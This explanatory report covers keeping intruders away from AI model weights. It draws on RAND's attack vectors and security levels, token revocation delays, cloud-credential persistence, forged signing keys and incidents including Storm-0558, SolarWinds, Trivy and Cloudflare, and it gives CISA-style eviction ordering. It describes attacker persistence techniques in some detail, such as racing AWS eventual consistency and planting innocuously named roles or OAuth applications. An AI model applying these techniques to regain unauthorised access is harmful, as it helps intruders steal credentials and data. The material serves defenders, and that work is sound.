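# Keeping Locked-Out Intruders Away from AI Model Weights

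## What does it mean to lock an intruder out, and why are model weights a special case?

Locking an intruder out of a computer system means removing whatever gives them access, such as a password, an open session or a device the system accepts. The first attempt can fail because an intruder who has spent time inside may have prepared another way back in. For most organisations, a failed attempt means further damage and a second clean-up. A developer of advanced AI models risks something worse, because its most valuable property is its model weights, which are files that an intruder could copy and run equally well on other machines.

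### What model weights are and where they lie

Model weights are the numbers that hold what an AI model has learned in training. Developers choose the model's structure, called its architecture, and then run a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights using a very large body of data. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files can run the model.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why a thief would want these files more than other things an AI company owns. Reproducing a leading model takes data, algorithms and enormous computing power. RAND cited training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model takes only the architecture, which a thief may be able to infer from the weights, and some computing power, at an estimated cost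 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These figures are for models of that time, but the argument depends only on a model costing far more to make than to run. The thief also escapes supervision, because a company can monitor what users ask for and block some of it only while the model runs on its own machines.

Possible thieves include criminal groups, terrorists, governments, and business rivals that want to avoid the expense of training their own models. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked and could not be recovered. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

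A model in use exists in several copies, and RAND considered five settings in which they need protection. The machines that train the model hold the weights first. Researchers then load copies to adjust the model further and test what it can do and how it behaves. The company may also run the model for its own staff, serve it to customers through an API (an interface through which other people's software sends requests), or give the weights to another organisation to run on its own premises. One poorly protected copy can undo good protection everywhere else, so RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a limited number of systems with controlled and monitored access.

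Keeping intruders away from weights is at least a clearly bounded task. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, compares weights with the know-how behind them. A researcher can give away a valuable technique in a short conversation, whereas weights are files in well-defined places, where people and programs use them in predictable ways.

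### One login from start to finish

On a researcher's first day at an AI company, the company checks who she is, opens an account for her, and registers a password and a small hardware security key to it. Registering a new device, key or authentication method to an account is called enrolment. The password and security key are now her credentials, which she will use to log in when she wants to test a new model. "Credential" is used broadly here to mean anything a system accepts as proof of identity. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties a person's identity to such a proof.

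On the day of the test she opens her laptop and types the password. The identity provider, a central system that checks logins for the whole company, then sends her security key a random value. The key signs the value with a secret it holds and returns the result for the identity provider to verify. An eavesdropper who recorded yesterday's exchange can't log in by replaying it, because today's value is different. NIST calls this exchange a challenge-response protocol, and the whole process of proving control of one's credentials is authentication.

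She will use many internal services, and repeating the full check at each one would be slow. The identity provider therefore issues a token, a short digital statement of who she is and when she logged in, and signs it with its signing key. The service that runs the tests checks the signature and opens a session, a period during which it accepts her requests without asking for the password again. Based on her team and role, the service lets her send questions to the model but blocks a request to download the weight file. Deciding what she may do in the session is called authorisation. It is separate from authentication, so the service can confirm who she is and still refuse her request.

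An intruder can get in without the password or the security key by stealing a token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If the researcher's token ends up in a log file or a support ticket, anyone who copies it can use it until it expires, as NHIMG, a trade publication on software accounts, points out. The signing key is even more useful to an intruder, because whoever has it can make valid tokens in the name of any employee, including one who is allowed to download the weights.

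*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), draft guidance that NIST wrote with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that recent incidents at major cloud providers centred on stolen, altered or forged tokens. Galluzzo explained in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that signing keys need particular care because an attacker who has one can forge tokens that look legitimate, which makes the attacks much harder to detect and deal with.

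Suppose the company notices strange activity in the researcher's session. It can revoke her token, declaring it invalid before it expires. It can also rotate her password, replacing it with a new one and revoking the old. Revoking the old credential is as important as issuing the new one. If a company issues a new signing key but leaves the old one valid, an intruder may still hold a working key. Galluzzo's advice to Fierce Network was to fully invalidate and destroy signing keys once they go out of use.

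Both measures miss an intruder who used an hour in the stolen session to enrol a phone as an additional way of logging in to her account. The phone is a separate credential, so it works without the old token or password. Anything that lets an intruder keep or regain access after a defensive action is called persistence. Eviction means removing the intruder along with every means of return they have prepared. A company that has revoked one token must therefore find and remove any other means of return before it has evicted the intruder.

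### Why a copy is different from access

Even if the company handles the stolen session badly, it can in principle still lock the intruder out by ending the session, removing the phone from the account and replacing the signing key. The intruder's next request will then fail, because the company's own machines grant access separately for each request. AI developers rely on the same control in their business. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes a statement from OpenAI that it offers outsiders its most capable models through an API so that the weights remain under control. A customer who abuses an API account can lose the account and, with it, access to the model.

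A copied weight file works without any credential. An intruder can load it on other hardware, where no identity provider checks their access and the company has no session to end. Even completely removing the intruder from the company's systems afterward doesn't stop them from using the copy, unless the file was encrypted and they didn't get the decryption key.

Nobody can recall stolen model weights. The same is true of a stolen customer list, but the list is only information about a business, while the weights are the working product. A stolen signing key becomes worthless once every service stops accepting it. Weights lose their value to a thief mainly as comparable models become available from other sources, and the defender of a leading model can hardly count on that happening soon.

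The defender therefore has to act before the copy is complete, a deadline that most incident response lacks. RAND assumed that a leading model's weights run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice and prevent, and a cap on outgoing data can lengthen the time a thief needs. Late discovery makes the deadline harder to meet, and RAND stated that most advanced persistent threats (skilled, patient attackers such as state hacking groups) remain in place for years before anyone discovers them. The evidence for this claim is weaker than its wording suggests, because RAND cites its own 2017 study of how long undisclosed software flaws survive, not how long intruders go unnoticed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted added that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders cannot check that, but it is a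 reason to treat the public record as an undercount.

### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing these risks comes from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, studied past attacks, and listed 38 attack vectors in nine categories. An attack vector is a distinct method that can bring an attacker closer to the weights.

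| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that lacks the latest updates |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff; using exposed passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Obtaining secret material on which a protocol depends |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data |
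| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a portable device; armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor that holds information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

Eleven of the 38 vectors fall in the three categories that deal with credentials and digital access control. Strong defenses in those three do not make up for neglecting the others, because any one category may give an intruder a separate way to reach the weights.

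RAND then defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Experts scored each vector from 1 to 5 for the chance that one operation of a given class could carry it out against an ordinary technology company. They rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for the three lower classes and feasible for at least one of the two upper ones, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them.

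Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, and each comes with a benchmark list of protective measures.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Means of the matching attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | OC1: one person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | OC2: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
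| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | OC3: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means and real access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | OC4: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | OC5: 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

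RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that models connected to the internet could not be protected from the most capable attackers. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation given top priority. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed estimates, and RAND itself says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions but renamed the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for know-how. The older abbreviations are still clear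 when only weights are being discussed.

### An intruder who expects to be found

RAND's list covers methods of reaching the weights and stealing them, but it has no entry for getting back in after being removed. RAND notes that a full operation has other parts. Eviction concerns an intruder whom the defender has already found once, and who expects to be found again and has prepared for it.

Such an intruder may hold several credentials and use only one, so the others attract no attention. They may also have added a device to an employee's account or created a new account with an unremarkable name. They have learned where the weight files are stored and which systems can read them, and once discovered, they also know something about how the company investigates. These attackers will often be OC3 or above, because waiting costs money, though even an OC2 attacker can keep a spare token. An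 employee who turns against the company starts with most of these advantages without breaking in.

The defender sees less of the intrusion, because logs cover only the activity that was recorded, and forged tokens can make the rest look like normal work. At the first lockout, the company does not know how many ways back in the intruder has, whether the copying has begun, or how much of the weight file the intruder already has.

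## Why does revoking a credential often fail to remove the intruder?

An intruder can keep access after a credential is revoked if another credential made from it still works, if some servers have not yet received the change, or if the intruder has a separate way in. Published incidents and tests point to five causes. Resetting the same password again does not fix any of them, and each needs its own remedy.

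### Credentials made from the revoked one still work

A login often produces two tokens. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, the user's software gets an access token, which it presents to services, and a refresh token, which it trades for a new access token when the old one expires. According to a Microsoft blog post, an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes and a refresh token lasts 14 days or more.

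An access token can keep working after the password behind it is revoked, because services have traditionally checked only the token's signature and expiry time. They do not check with the identity provider that the account is still open. According to Microsoft, this used to leave revoked Microsoft 365 users with access for up to an hour by default. An overlooked refresh token is worse, because an intruder can keep using it to get new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it.

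Cloud platforms also issue temporary credentials. On AWS, Amazon's cloud service, someone with a long-term access key can use it to start a session with its own expiry time, and deleting the key does not by itself end the session. Rapid7's *Investigating Persistence Mechanisms in AWS* warns that such sessions can survive long after a company believes an incident is over. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes an intruder who entered the AWS management console through a temporary session labelled "admin", without a second proof of identity. A responder who searched the logs only for the original key could miss what the intruder did in that session.

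A stronger login does not solve this, because the intruder takes over the session after the user has logged in. Even the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the login standard that many hardware security keys use, argues in *FIDO and the Shared Signals Framework* (2025) that services must keep evaluating a session after it has opened.

Making access tokens expire sooner helps a little, but Graslie, in *Where Continuous Access Evaluation Stops Being Continuous*, notes that this hurt performance and reliability, and that an intruder could still do damage before a short-lived token expired. A service could also check each token it receives with the identity provider, which requires an extra exchange. Microsoft chose to have the identity provider alert services when something changes, an approach it calls Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*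 (2026) dates CAE's general release to January 2022.

Suppose an administrator disables the researcher's account while an intruder is using her session. Entra ID sends a message to the services that subscribe to such events. When the intruder makes another request, the service refuses the token, although its signature is valid and its expiry time has not passed, and demands a new one from Entra ID. With the account disabled, Entra ID will not issue it. Graslie lists the other triggers:

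- deletion of the account
- a change or reset of the password
- the switching on of multifactor authentication (a login that needs a second proof besides the password)
- an administrator's order to revoke all of a user's refresh tokens
- a finding by Microsoft's detection system that the user is at high risk

Microsoft describes the effect as "near real time", but CTHFM's *Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE)*, a guide for security analysts, allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes. Which services take part matters more than the delay. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* lists email, chat and document storage as the first. Azure DevOps, where developers keep code and run builds, joined only in late 2025, according to Microsoft's announcement (Wong, 2025). An AI developer therefore has to check whether the systems that can read its weights receive these signals. Microsoft's *Build resilience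 by using Continuous Access Evaluation* explains that Entra ID can issue longer-lived tokens because services can now reject them early. If a signal never arrives, an intruder could therefore have more time than before.

CAE connects Entra ID with services built to receive its signals. Most companies also use products from other suppliers, and for these the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, has developed a common way to send security events. In September 2025 it approved the Shared Signals Framework, which governs how messages are delivered, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines events such as "session revoked" (OpenID Foundation, 2025). Products that implement both may still not work smoothly together. The foundation has drafted a further profile that sets out the minimum each product must support. According to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for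 Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the draft went back for changes in September 2026 after reviewers commented on it, and a new round of review will follow.

### The revocation has not reached every server

In AWS, a role is an identity that people or programs take on temporarily. AWS can end a role's live sessions by attaching a rule that denies their requests. An intruder with enough rights can remove the rule, and has a few seconds to do so because of how AWS is designed.

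Revoking a credential often fails on AWS because AWS separates managing identities from enforcing the rules about them. According to AWS, its control plane, where administrators create and change identities, shows a change immediately. The data plane, which decides whether to allow each request across Amazon's services, catches up later. Engineers call this eventual consistency, and it helps very large systems stay fast. Agavriloae, in *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, put the delay at about four seconds. During that time, an intruder who is watching can see the new restriction and cancel it before it takes effect.

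After Agavriloae reported the problem, AWS stopped deleted access keys from creating new ones, but other ways to regain access remained open when he wrote. His company, OFFENSAI, released a tool that lets defenders test their procedures against an automated intruder of this kind, and Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes an outside trial of it. The tester gave the tool full administrator rights, then tried to remove them. He attached rules that denied everything, including AWS's ready-made quarantine rules. He also deactivated the key, deleted the role and ran AWS's automated containment procedures. The tool recovered each time. Very fast scripts sometimes beat it, but the tester cautioned that they exploited this tool's timing and might fail against another.

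A service control policy did work. A customer with several AWS accounts can group them into an organisation and set such a policy above them all, where an intruder with complete control of one account has no power over it. Agavriloae recommends applying the policy before deleting keys and ending sessions.

He also writes that the policy takes effect immediately, but that claim seems too strong. In *SCP Propagation Delays and Session Revocation*, Ahmed attached a policy and found that a request it should have blocked still went through after AWS listed the policy as attached. Organisation-level restrictions also take time to spread. They work because the intruder cannot remove them while they spread, but responders should still look for any identity the intruder created during the delay.

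The method is unavailable to a customer with a single standalone account, and it does not restrict identities in the management account, which controls the organisation. Intruders do get into management accounts. Wiz's *From stolen cloud key to persistence-as-a-service* (2025) summarises a case in which a leaked key belonging to a management account user was abused from five internet addresses over 150 minutes. Sonrai sells a product that relies on service control policies, and its tester helped to improve the tool before its release, so his agreement with Agavriloae is not fully independent. In the tests, the intruder could already edit identities. Someone with a stolen key that can only read files cannot undo a restriction this way, which is a good reason to give very few accounts the right to change others.

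Google's delay can be much longer. Leon, in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, reports ten trials by the security company Aikido. In each, the testers created a key, deleted it and kept sending requests until none succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and 5 per cent in another. Google told users that a deleted key could no longer make requests.

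One other kind of Google credential stopped working in about one minute and another in about five seconds, so Google's size hardly makes the long delay unavoidable. Google nevertheless closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Ten trials can't establish the worst case, and Leon advises treating key deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching for use of the key throughout.

What an intruder can do to model weights depends on how long a deleted credential keeps working. Copying one terabyte in four seconds would take a 2-terabit-per-second connection, so the danger in a four-second delay is that the intruder creates another credential. Over 23 minutes, about 6 gigabits per second would be enough to copy the same terabyte. Aikido tested keys for services such as Gemini and Maps, and a developer would normally protect its weights with something else, but it still needs to know how long its own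 credentials keep working after deletion.

People can be slower than any of these systems. The journalist Krebs (2026) reported in *Lessons Learned from CISA's Recent GitHub Leak* that a contractor had left dozens of CISA's internal credentials in a public code repository for almost six months. After Krebs alerted CISA, the agency took more than 48 hours to invalidate the AWS keys and many of the other secrets. CISA blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections with partners. A company that does not know what depends on a key will hesitate to revoke it, and the intruder can use the key in the meantime.

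### The intruder has added credentials of their own

An intruder who gets into an account can grant an application lasting access to it. Many services let applications connect to a user's account through OAuth, a protocol that gives the application its own tokens, so it never needs the password. Calendar programs can use OAuth to read someone's appointments, but an intruder's program can also use it to read their mail.

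In the older form of the attack, the intruder tricks the user into approving a malicious application. The user logs in on Microsoft's real page, passes any second check and then sees the application's request for permission. Krebs on Security (2021) warned that an approved application stays in the account until someone removes it, even after a password reset. The reset changes how the user logs in but doesn't revoke the permission.

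More recent research concerns applications that intruders register inside the victim's own organisation. SecurityBrief distinguishes these internal, or "second-party", applications from third-party ones. They are harder to spot because a new internal application can look like a colleague's work. Proofpoint, a security company, built a tool to demonstrate the method and described a real incident it had detected. In a separate campaign, Proofpoint found intruders creating internal applications with permission to read and send mail and to keep access while the user was away. Some were named with a short random string and others with the email address of the compromised account. Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks. Its reports confirm that criminals use the method, but do not establish how common it is.

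An intruder in a cloud account can similarly create another way in. In Datadog's case, the intruder used the temporary session to create a role with the reassuring name "SupportAWS" and let an AWS account outside the company use it. Ending the first session and deleting the first key would have left this role in place. A guide to reading AWS logs treats a new user created by a compromised server identity as a sign that the intruder means to stay.

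Responders can fix this by comparing the applications, users and roles that exist now with those that existed before the intrusion, and removing any that nobody can account for. They must also revoke the tokens and secrets of any application they remove. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* discusses using CAE to revoke an application's tokens, as CAE already does for a person's. To prevent a repeat, a company can let only a few administrators register applications or approve their permissions. An intruder can keep access in much the same way by enrolling a phone or security key on a person's login.

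### The intruder can make new tokens

An intruder with a signing key can forge a new token as soon as one is revoked. In 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

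The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, in June 2023, when its security staff saw odd access to its mail systems. A rule they had written raised alerts the next day. The rule relied on a detailed log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft at first assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen ordinary credentials. Ten days after the State Department contacted it, Microsoft discovered that the intruders were presenting tokens its identity system had never issued. Resetting the officials' passwords would not have removed the intruders, who were not using them.

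Two weaknesses made the stolen key more useful. Microsoft had created it for consumer accounts, but a flaw led the company's business email service to accept tokens signed with it. The key also dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. The Board found that Microsoft still replaced its consumer signing keys by hand. After this manual process contributed to a major outage, Microsoft "stopped key rotation entirely in 2021", according to a passage from the Board quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft roasted by CSRD over security key theft*. BTW Media's *Microsoft, Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* reports that the company then introduced neither automatic replacement nor an alert for keys that were too old.

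Microsoft stopped rotating its signing keys because a mistake could cut off its customers. A short pause made sense, but two years later its services still accepted the stolen key. If Microsoft had retired that key on schedule, tokens signed with it in 2023 would have failed, no matter when it was stolen. Rotation still might not have prevented the intrusion, because a thief who still had access to where Microsoft kept its keys could have taken the replacement too.

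Nobody outside the group seems to know whether that was possible. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses, but by the time of the Board's report it still could not say how or when Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It had publicly named a crash dump, a file that software saves when it fails, as the most probable source. IT Pro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports that the Board found this was only a theory, and that Microsoft corrected its statement in March 2024.

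A company whose signing key has been stolen has to make every service reject that key, and it has to store the new key somewhere the intruder has not reached. It should also check that each service accepts only the keys meant for that service. It can detect forged tokens by comparing the tokens its services have accepted with the identity provider's record of tokens issued.

### The original way in, or a forgotten secret, is still open

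An intruder who loses every credential can still return by the route they first used, or by one that nobody has found. The American security company Volexity (2020) dealt with three incidents at one think tank involving a group it named Dark Halo. In the first, the group had several backdoors and other malicious programs in the network and had gone unnoticed for several years. After Volexity removed the group, it came back by exploiting a flaw in the administration panel of the organisation's Microsoft email server, and it also got past the second login check on a user's mailbox. After being removed again, it returned in June and July 2020 through SolarWinds Orion, a program the organisation used to manage its network.

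Accounts of the first return differ. Zetter's *Inside Everywhere All the Time* attributes it to a backdoor the group had planted earlier, while Volexity's summary of the second incident cites the flaw in the email server. Both may be true, since the group used several methods. Changing passwords alone would not have closed either route.

Reuters' *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months* (2020) recounts that Volexity's team was in the last stages of removing the intruders when a pattern in the logs showed that they had broken back in and reached the email system. Reuters called such returns common in this line of work. SecurityWeek reports that the team suspected the SolarWinds machine in the third breach but did not know exactly how the group had got in. Defenders may therefore have to end a clean-up without knowing the original route, so close monitoring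 afterwards is part of the remedy.

A determined group can also change its methods. Sophos' *Crimson Palace* describes intruders at a government organisation who went quiet in August 2023, after Sophos blocked the programs they used to control infected machines. They returned with new techniques by the end of September, so a few quiet weeks are poor evidence that an intruder has gone.

Forgotten secrets are a simpler and very common problem. Truffle Security, which searches for exposed credentials, tested 10,616 leaked AWS keys in 2026 and found that 88 per cent still worked, according to IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026). Half of the working keys with a known creation date were more than five years old. Among users whose keys Truffle could list, only 13.7 per cent had a newer key beside the leaked one. AWS had already detected and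 restricted 929 of the users, but their owners had left the keys valid.

The largest single source was Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. Truffle found 8,482 working AWS keys there in 3,394 public datasets, most of which were copies of public code repackaged for training. Deleting a key from the original file doesn't remove it from those copies, so the owner has to revoke the key. The count doesn't show how many of the keys an intruder has used, but it indicates that a company recovering from a break-in should search well beyond the credentials it knows the intruder took.

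### Matching the signs to the remedy

One intrusion can involve several causes, as Datadog's did, so responders need to check for all five. They will see the signs below only if the company logs the relevant events and stores the logs where the intruder cannot alter them.

| Cause | Sign in the logs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credentials still work | An old session stays active after a password reset or key deletion; someone created temporary credentials shortly before it | End all sessions and revoke refresh tokens; use services that act on revocation signals |
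| Revocation is still spreading | A deleted credential succeeds; a new restriction disappears within seconds | Restrict the identity from organisation level first; wait out the known delay; look for identities created during it |
| The intruder added credentials | A new application, user or role has an odd or falsely official name, broad permissions or a link to an outside account | Remove it with its tokens and secrets; limit who can create or approve such access |
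| The intruder has a signing key | A service accepts a token that the identity provider has no record of issuing, or one signed with an old or unsuitable key | Make every service reject the key; replace it; automate rotation and raise an alert when a key is too old |
| The original hole or a forgotten secret remains | Activity resumes after the clean-up, through the same system or with a secret older than the incident | Find and close the route; revoke exposed secrets; keep monitoring after the intruder seems to have gone |

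## In what order, and how often, should credentials be replaced?

A company should first replace the credentials that can produce other credentials, working from machines and over channels that the intruder cannot reach. If it starts with ordinary credentials, the intruder can use a more powerful one that has not been replaced yet to collect each replacement. Between incidents, how often the company should replace credentials depends on how quickly an intruder could get back in and how burdensome each replacement is.

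### An eviction from start to finish

In *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), CISA divides the work of removing intruders into preparation, eviction and aftercare, and tells US government departments to complete the eviction steps in the order listed. The guidance was for departments that intruders had reached through tampered versions of SolarWinds Orion, in a campaign the US government attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. CISA had been responding to the campaign for months and presumably drew on that work, but it gives no data comparing this order with any other.

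To prepare, responders first find out how far the intrusion has spread, without alerting the intruder. They list the systems that accept one another's logins, because a credential stolen from one may work in all of them. Then they trace which credentials the compromised server held and which systems those credentials gave access to. If they can't show that all the activity they traced was harmless, they should assume that the intruder has the most powerful credentials the server held.

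During the search, responders must keep their plans off any system the intruder may be reading. CISA calls this out-of-band communication, and it could mean using phones and accounts with no link to the company's network. Staff also reduce the number of machines that can reach the internet, and ask colleagues to leave their computers on throughout the eviction. A laptop that is switched off misses the changes and may bring the intruder's program back when it reconnects. CISA suggests confining such machines to a small isolated network until someone has checked them.

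The eviction starts with disconnecting the organisation's network from the internet, which CISA expects to last three to five days. During that time, programs the intruder left behind can't receive instructions, and the intruder can't use stolen passwords from outside. An organisation may disconnect only the compromised machines if it can identify all of them, but CISA warns that an intruder with many stolen credentials often looks like an ordinary user. A company that keeps its systems in the cloud has no single connection to cut, so it has to block logins and restrict its cloud accounts from a higher administrative level.

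Staff then replace the secret on which the other logins depend. On a Windows network, a central directory called Active Directory issues tickets, which work much like tokens. It protects them with the password of an account named krbtgt, so anyone who has that password can forge a ticket for any user. Windows also accepts tickets made with the previous password, so forged tickets would still work after a single reset. CISA requires two resets, the second only after the first has reached every server. While they wait, staff can delete the malicious programs they have found.

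After this, they remove any second-factor device that nobody can account for and rebuild the machines the intruder altered. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current guide to handling incidents, adds that an organisation may even have to replace the hardware if the intruder is highly skilled and not all of their methods are known.

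Next, administrators start using clean computers reserved for administrative work. CISA puts the setup of these computers at this step, but a company would do better to have them ready before the eviction begins. Otherwise, an administrator may type the first new password on a machine that is recording keystrokes.

CISA puts the reset of all remaining passwords and keys after the rebuilding of computers, because an infected computer would pass its owner's new password to the intruder. Its list starts with administrators and the accounts that software uses, then moves to every user, every machine's local administrator and the network equipment.

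For cloud accounts, staff first cut the links between the cloud and the organisation's own network, then secure the cloud administrators' accounts, and then revoke all existing tokens. They secure the administrators' accounts before revoking tokens because an intruder who still controlled one of those accounts could create new tokens. Finally, staff restart every server and workstation and check that each task is complete on each machine.

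Senior leaders decide when to reconnect. Close monitoring follows for days and weeks because CISA had found this group extremely patient. CISA also tells staff to monitor failed logins after the resets. Some will come from a forgotten program that still has the old password, which reveals a dependency the company had missed. Others may come from the intruder. Once every program has its new credential, nobody has a legitimate reason to use the old one, so an attempt to use it is a good warning sign.

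In July 2025 CISA released software based on its experience, announced in *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025). Jermaine Roebuck, who leads threat hunting at CISA, told the news site MeriTalk that organisations had long struggled with "the correct sequencing of actions". According to CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool*, a responder enters the techniques the intruder used and receives a plan drawn from a database of more than 100 countermeasures. Each entry explains the countermeasure's purpose and risks, and what to prepare beforehand. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool User Guide* describes ready-made plans for threats such as ransomware and the hacking group Volt Typhoon.

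The tool helps a team remember what to do, but its only input is the intruder's behaviour. It cannot show which credentials to replace first, because that requires a map of the company's own credentials, which the company has to make itself.

### Which credentials can produce others

In the small example below, an arrow means that whoever holds the upper item can obtain or make the lower one.

```
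          administrator's computer
                     |
                     v
          administrator's login
             |               |
             v               v
        signing key    build-system token
             |               |
             v               v
     employees' tokens   storage key
             |               |
             +-------+-------+
                     |
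                     v
                weight files
```

Suppose an intruder has the build-system token and has used it to read the storage key for the model weights. The company notices odd use of the storage key and replaces it. The build system needs the new key, so the company puts it where the build system can read it, and the intruder reads it there too. Even replacing the storage key every hour would not lock the intruder out while the build-system token still works.

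The rule for every arrow in the map is to revoke the upper item before creating a new lower one. Here the company would start with the administrator's computer and login, then move to the signing key and the build-system token, and finish with the storage key and the employees' tokens.

In routine rotation, engineers usually avoid an outage by issuing the new credential, moving each program over to it, and revoking the old one once nothing uses it. During an intrusion, this overlap gives the intruder time to steal the new credentials. Revoking first is safer, although some programs will stop until they receive their new credentials.

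Real maps often contain loops. For example, the build system may install software on the administrator's computer, which would add an arrow from the build-system token back to the top. No item in a loop is safe to replace first, because the intruder can reach its replacement from another item in the loop. The company has to revoke everything in the loop at once, or stop the intruder from using any of it during the replacement. Disconnecting the network stops the intruder, which is one reason to accept several days offline.

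### Trivy, 2026: a rotation that took several days

The company Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free program that searches other software for known security flaws. Many developers run it automatically in their build systems on GitHub, a site for storing and building code. Anyone who can alter Trivy can therefore run code where other companies keep their credentials.

Snyk, another security company, dates the first theft to 28 February 2026. An attacker exploited one of the project's automated workflows and took a token belonging to a software account called aqua-bot. At least 33 workflows used this token. On 1 March the intruder used it to hide the Trivy code temporarily, delete many past releases and publish a malicious extension for a code editor. They also took more credentials from the build system.

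The Trivy team disclosed the incident the same day and started replacing its credentials, but this took a few days and the team did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to the project's security advisory, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, the intruder could have used a still-valid token to take the new secrets as the team created them. Snyk quotes the team's admission that the attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

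The intruder returned on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the intruder redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, along with all seven labels on a companion add-on, and used the aqua-bot account to release an infected version of Trivy itself. Build systems that fetched the add-on by its label ran the malicious code, which collected cloud credentials, keys and other secrets, sent them to the intruder, and then ran the real scan so that everything seemed normal.

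Aqua Security says it contained the attack at about 20:38 that evening, but its own list of affected versions shows the main add-on as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the intruder published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal code public. Aqua Security concluded that the intruder had regained access after the containment, so this was the second failed eviction in a month.

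Microsoft (2026) likewise traced the March attack to an earlier incident that the maintainers had not fully cleaned up. It also reported that the campaign then spread to other developers' tools, including, on 24 March, LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models. An AI company could therefore have lost credentials through this campaign even if it had no dealings with Aqua Security.

The public accounts do not settle how the intruder kept access between 1 and 19 March. Aqua Security writes that the rotation was incomplete and that some old credentials still worked. According to the advisory, the intruder may also have captured new ones. A better list of credentials would have fixed the first problem, and replacing them in a better order would have fixed the second. Both problems may have occurred. Sharing one token across 33 workflows makes each problem more likely, because every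 workflow is another place to update and another reason to keep the old token valid longer.

After the March attack, the company disabled all automated actions, software accounts and tokens across its open-source projects, which comes much closer to revoking everything at once. It found no sign that the intruder had reached its commercial products, which it said shared no code repositories, secrets or signing systems with the open-source projects. A map like the one above would therefore have shown no arrows between the two.

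### Cloudflare, 2023: four credentials out of thousands

A company can replace credentials in the right order and still fail by missing a few. In October 2023 an intruder broke into Okta, an identity provider for many businesses, and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network. Cloudflare set out to replace them all. According to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, it replaced thousands but left out one token and three software accounts because staff believed nothing used them.

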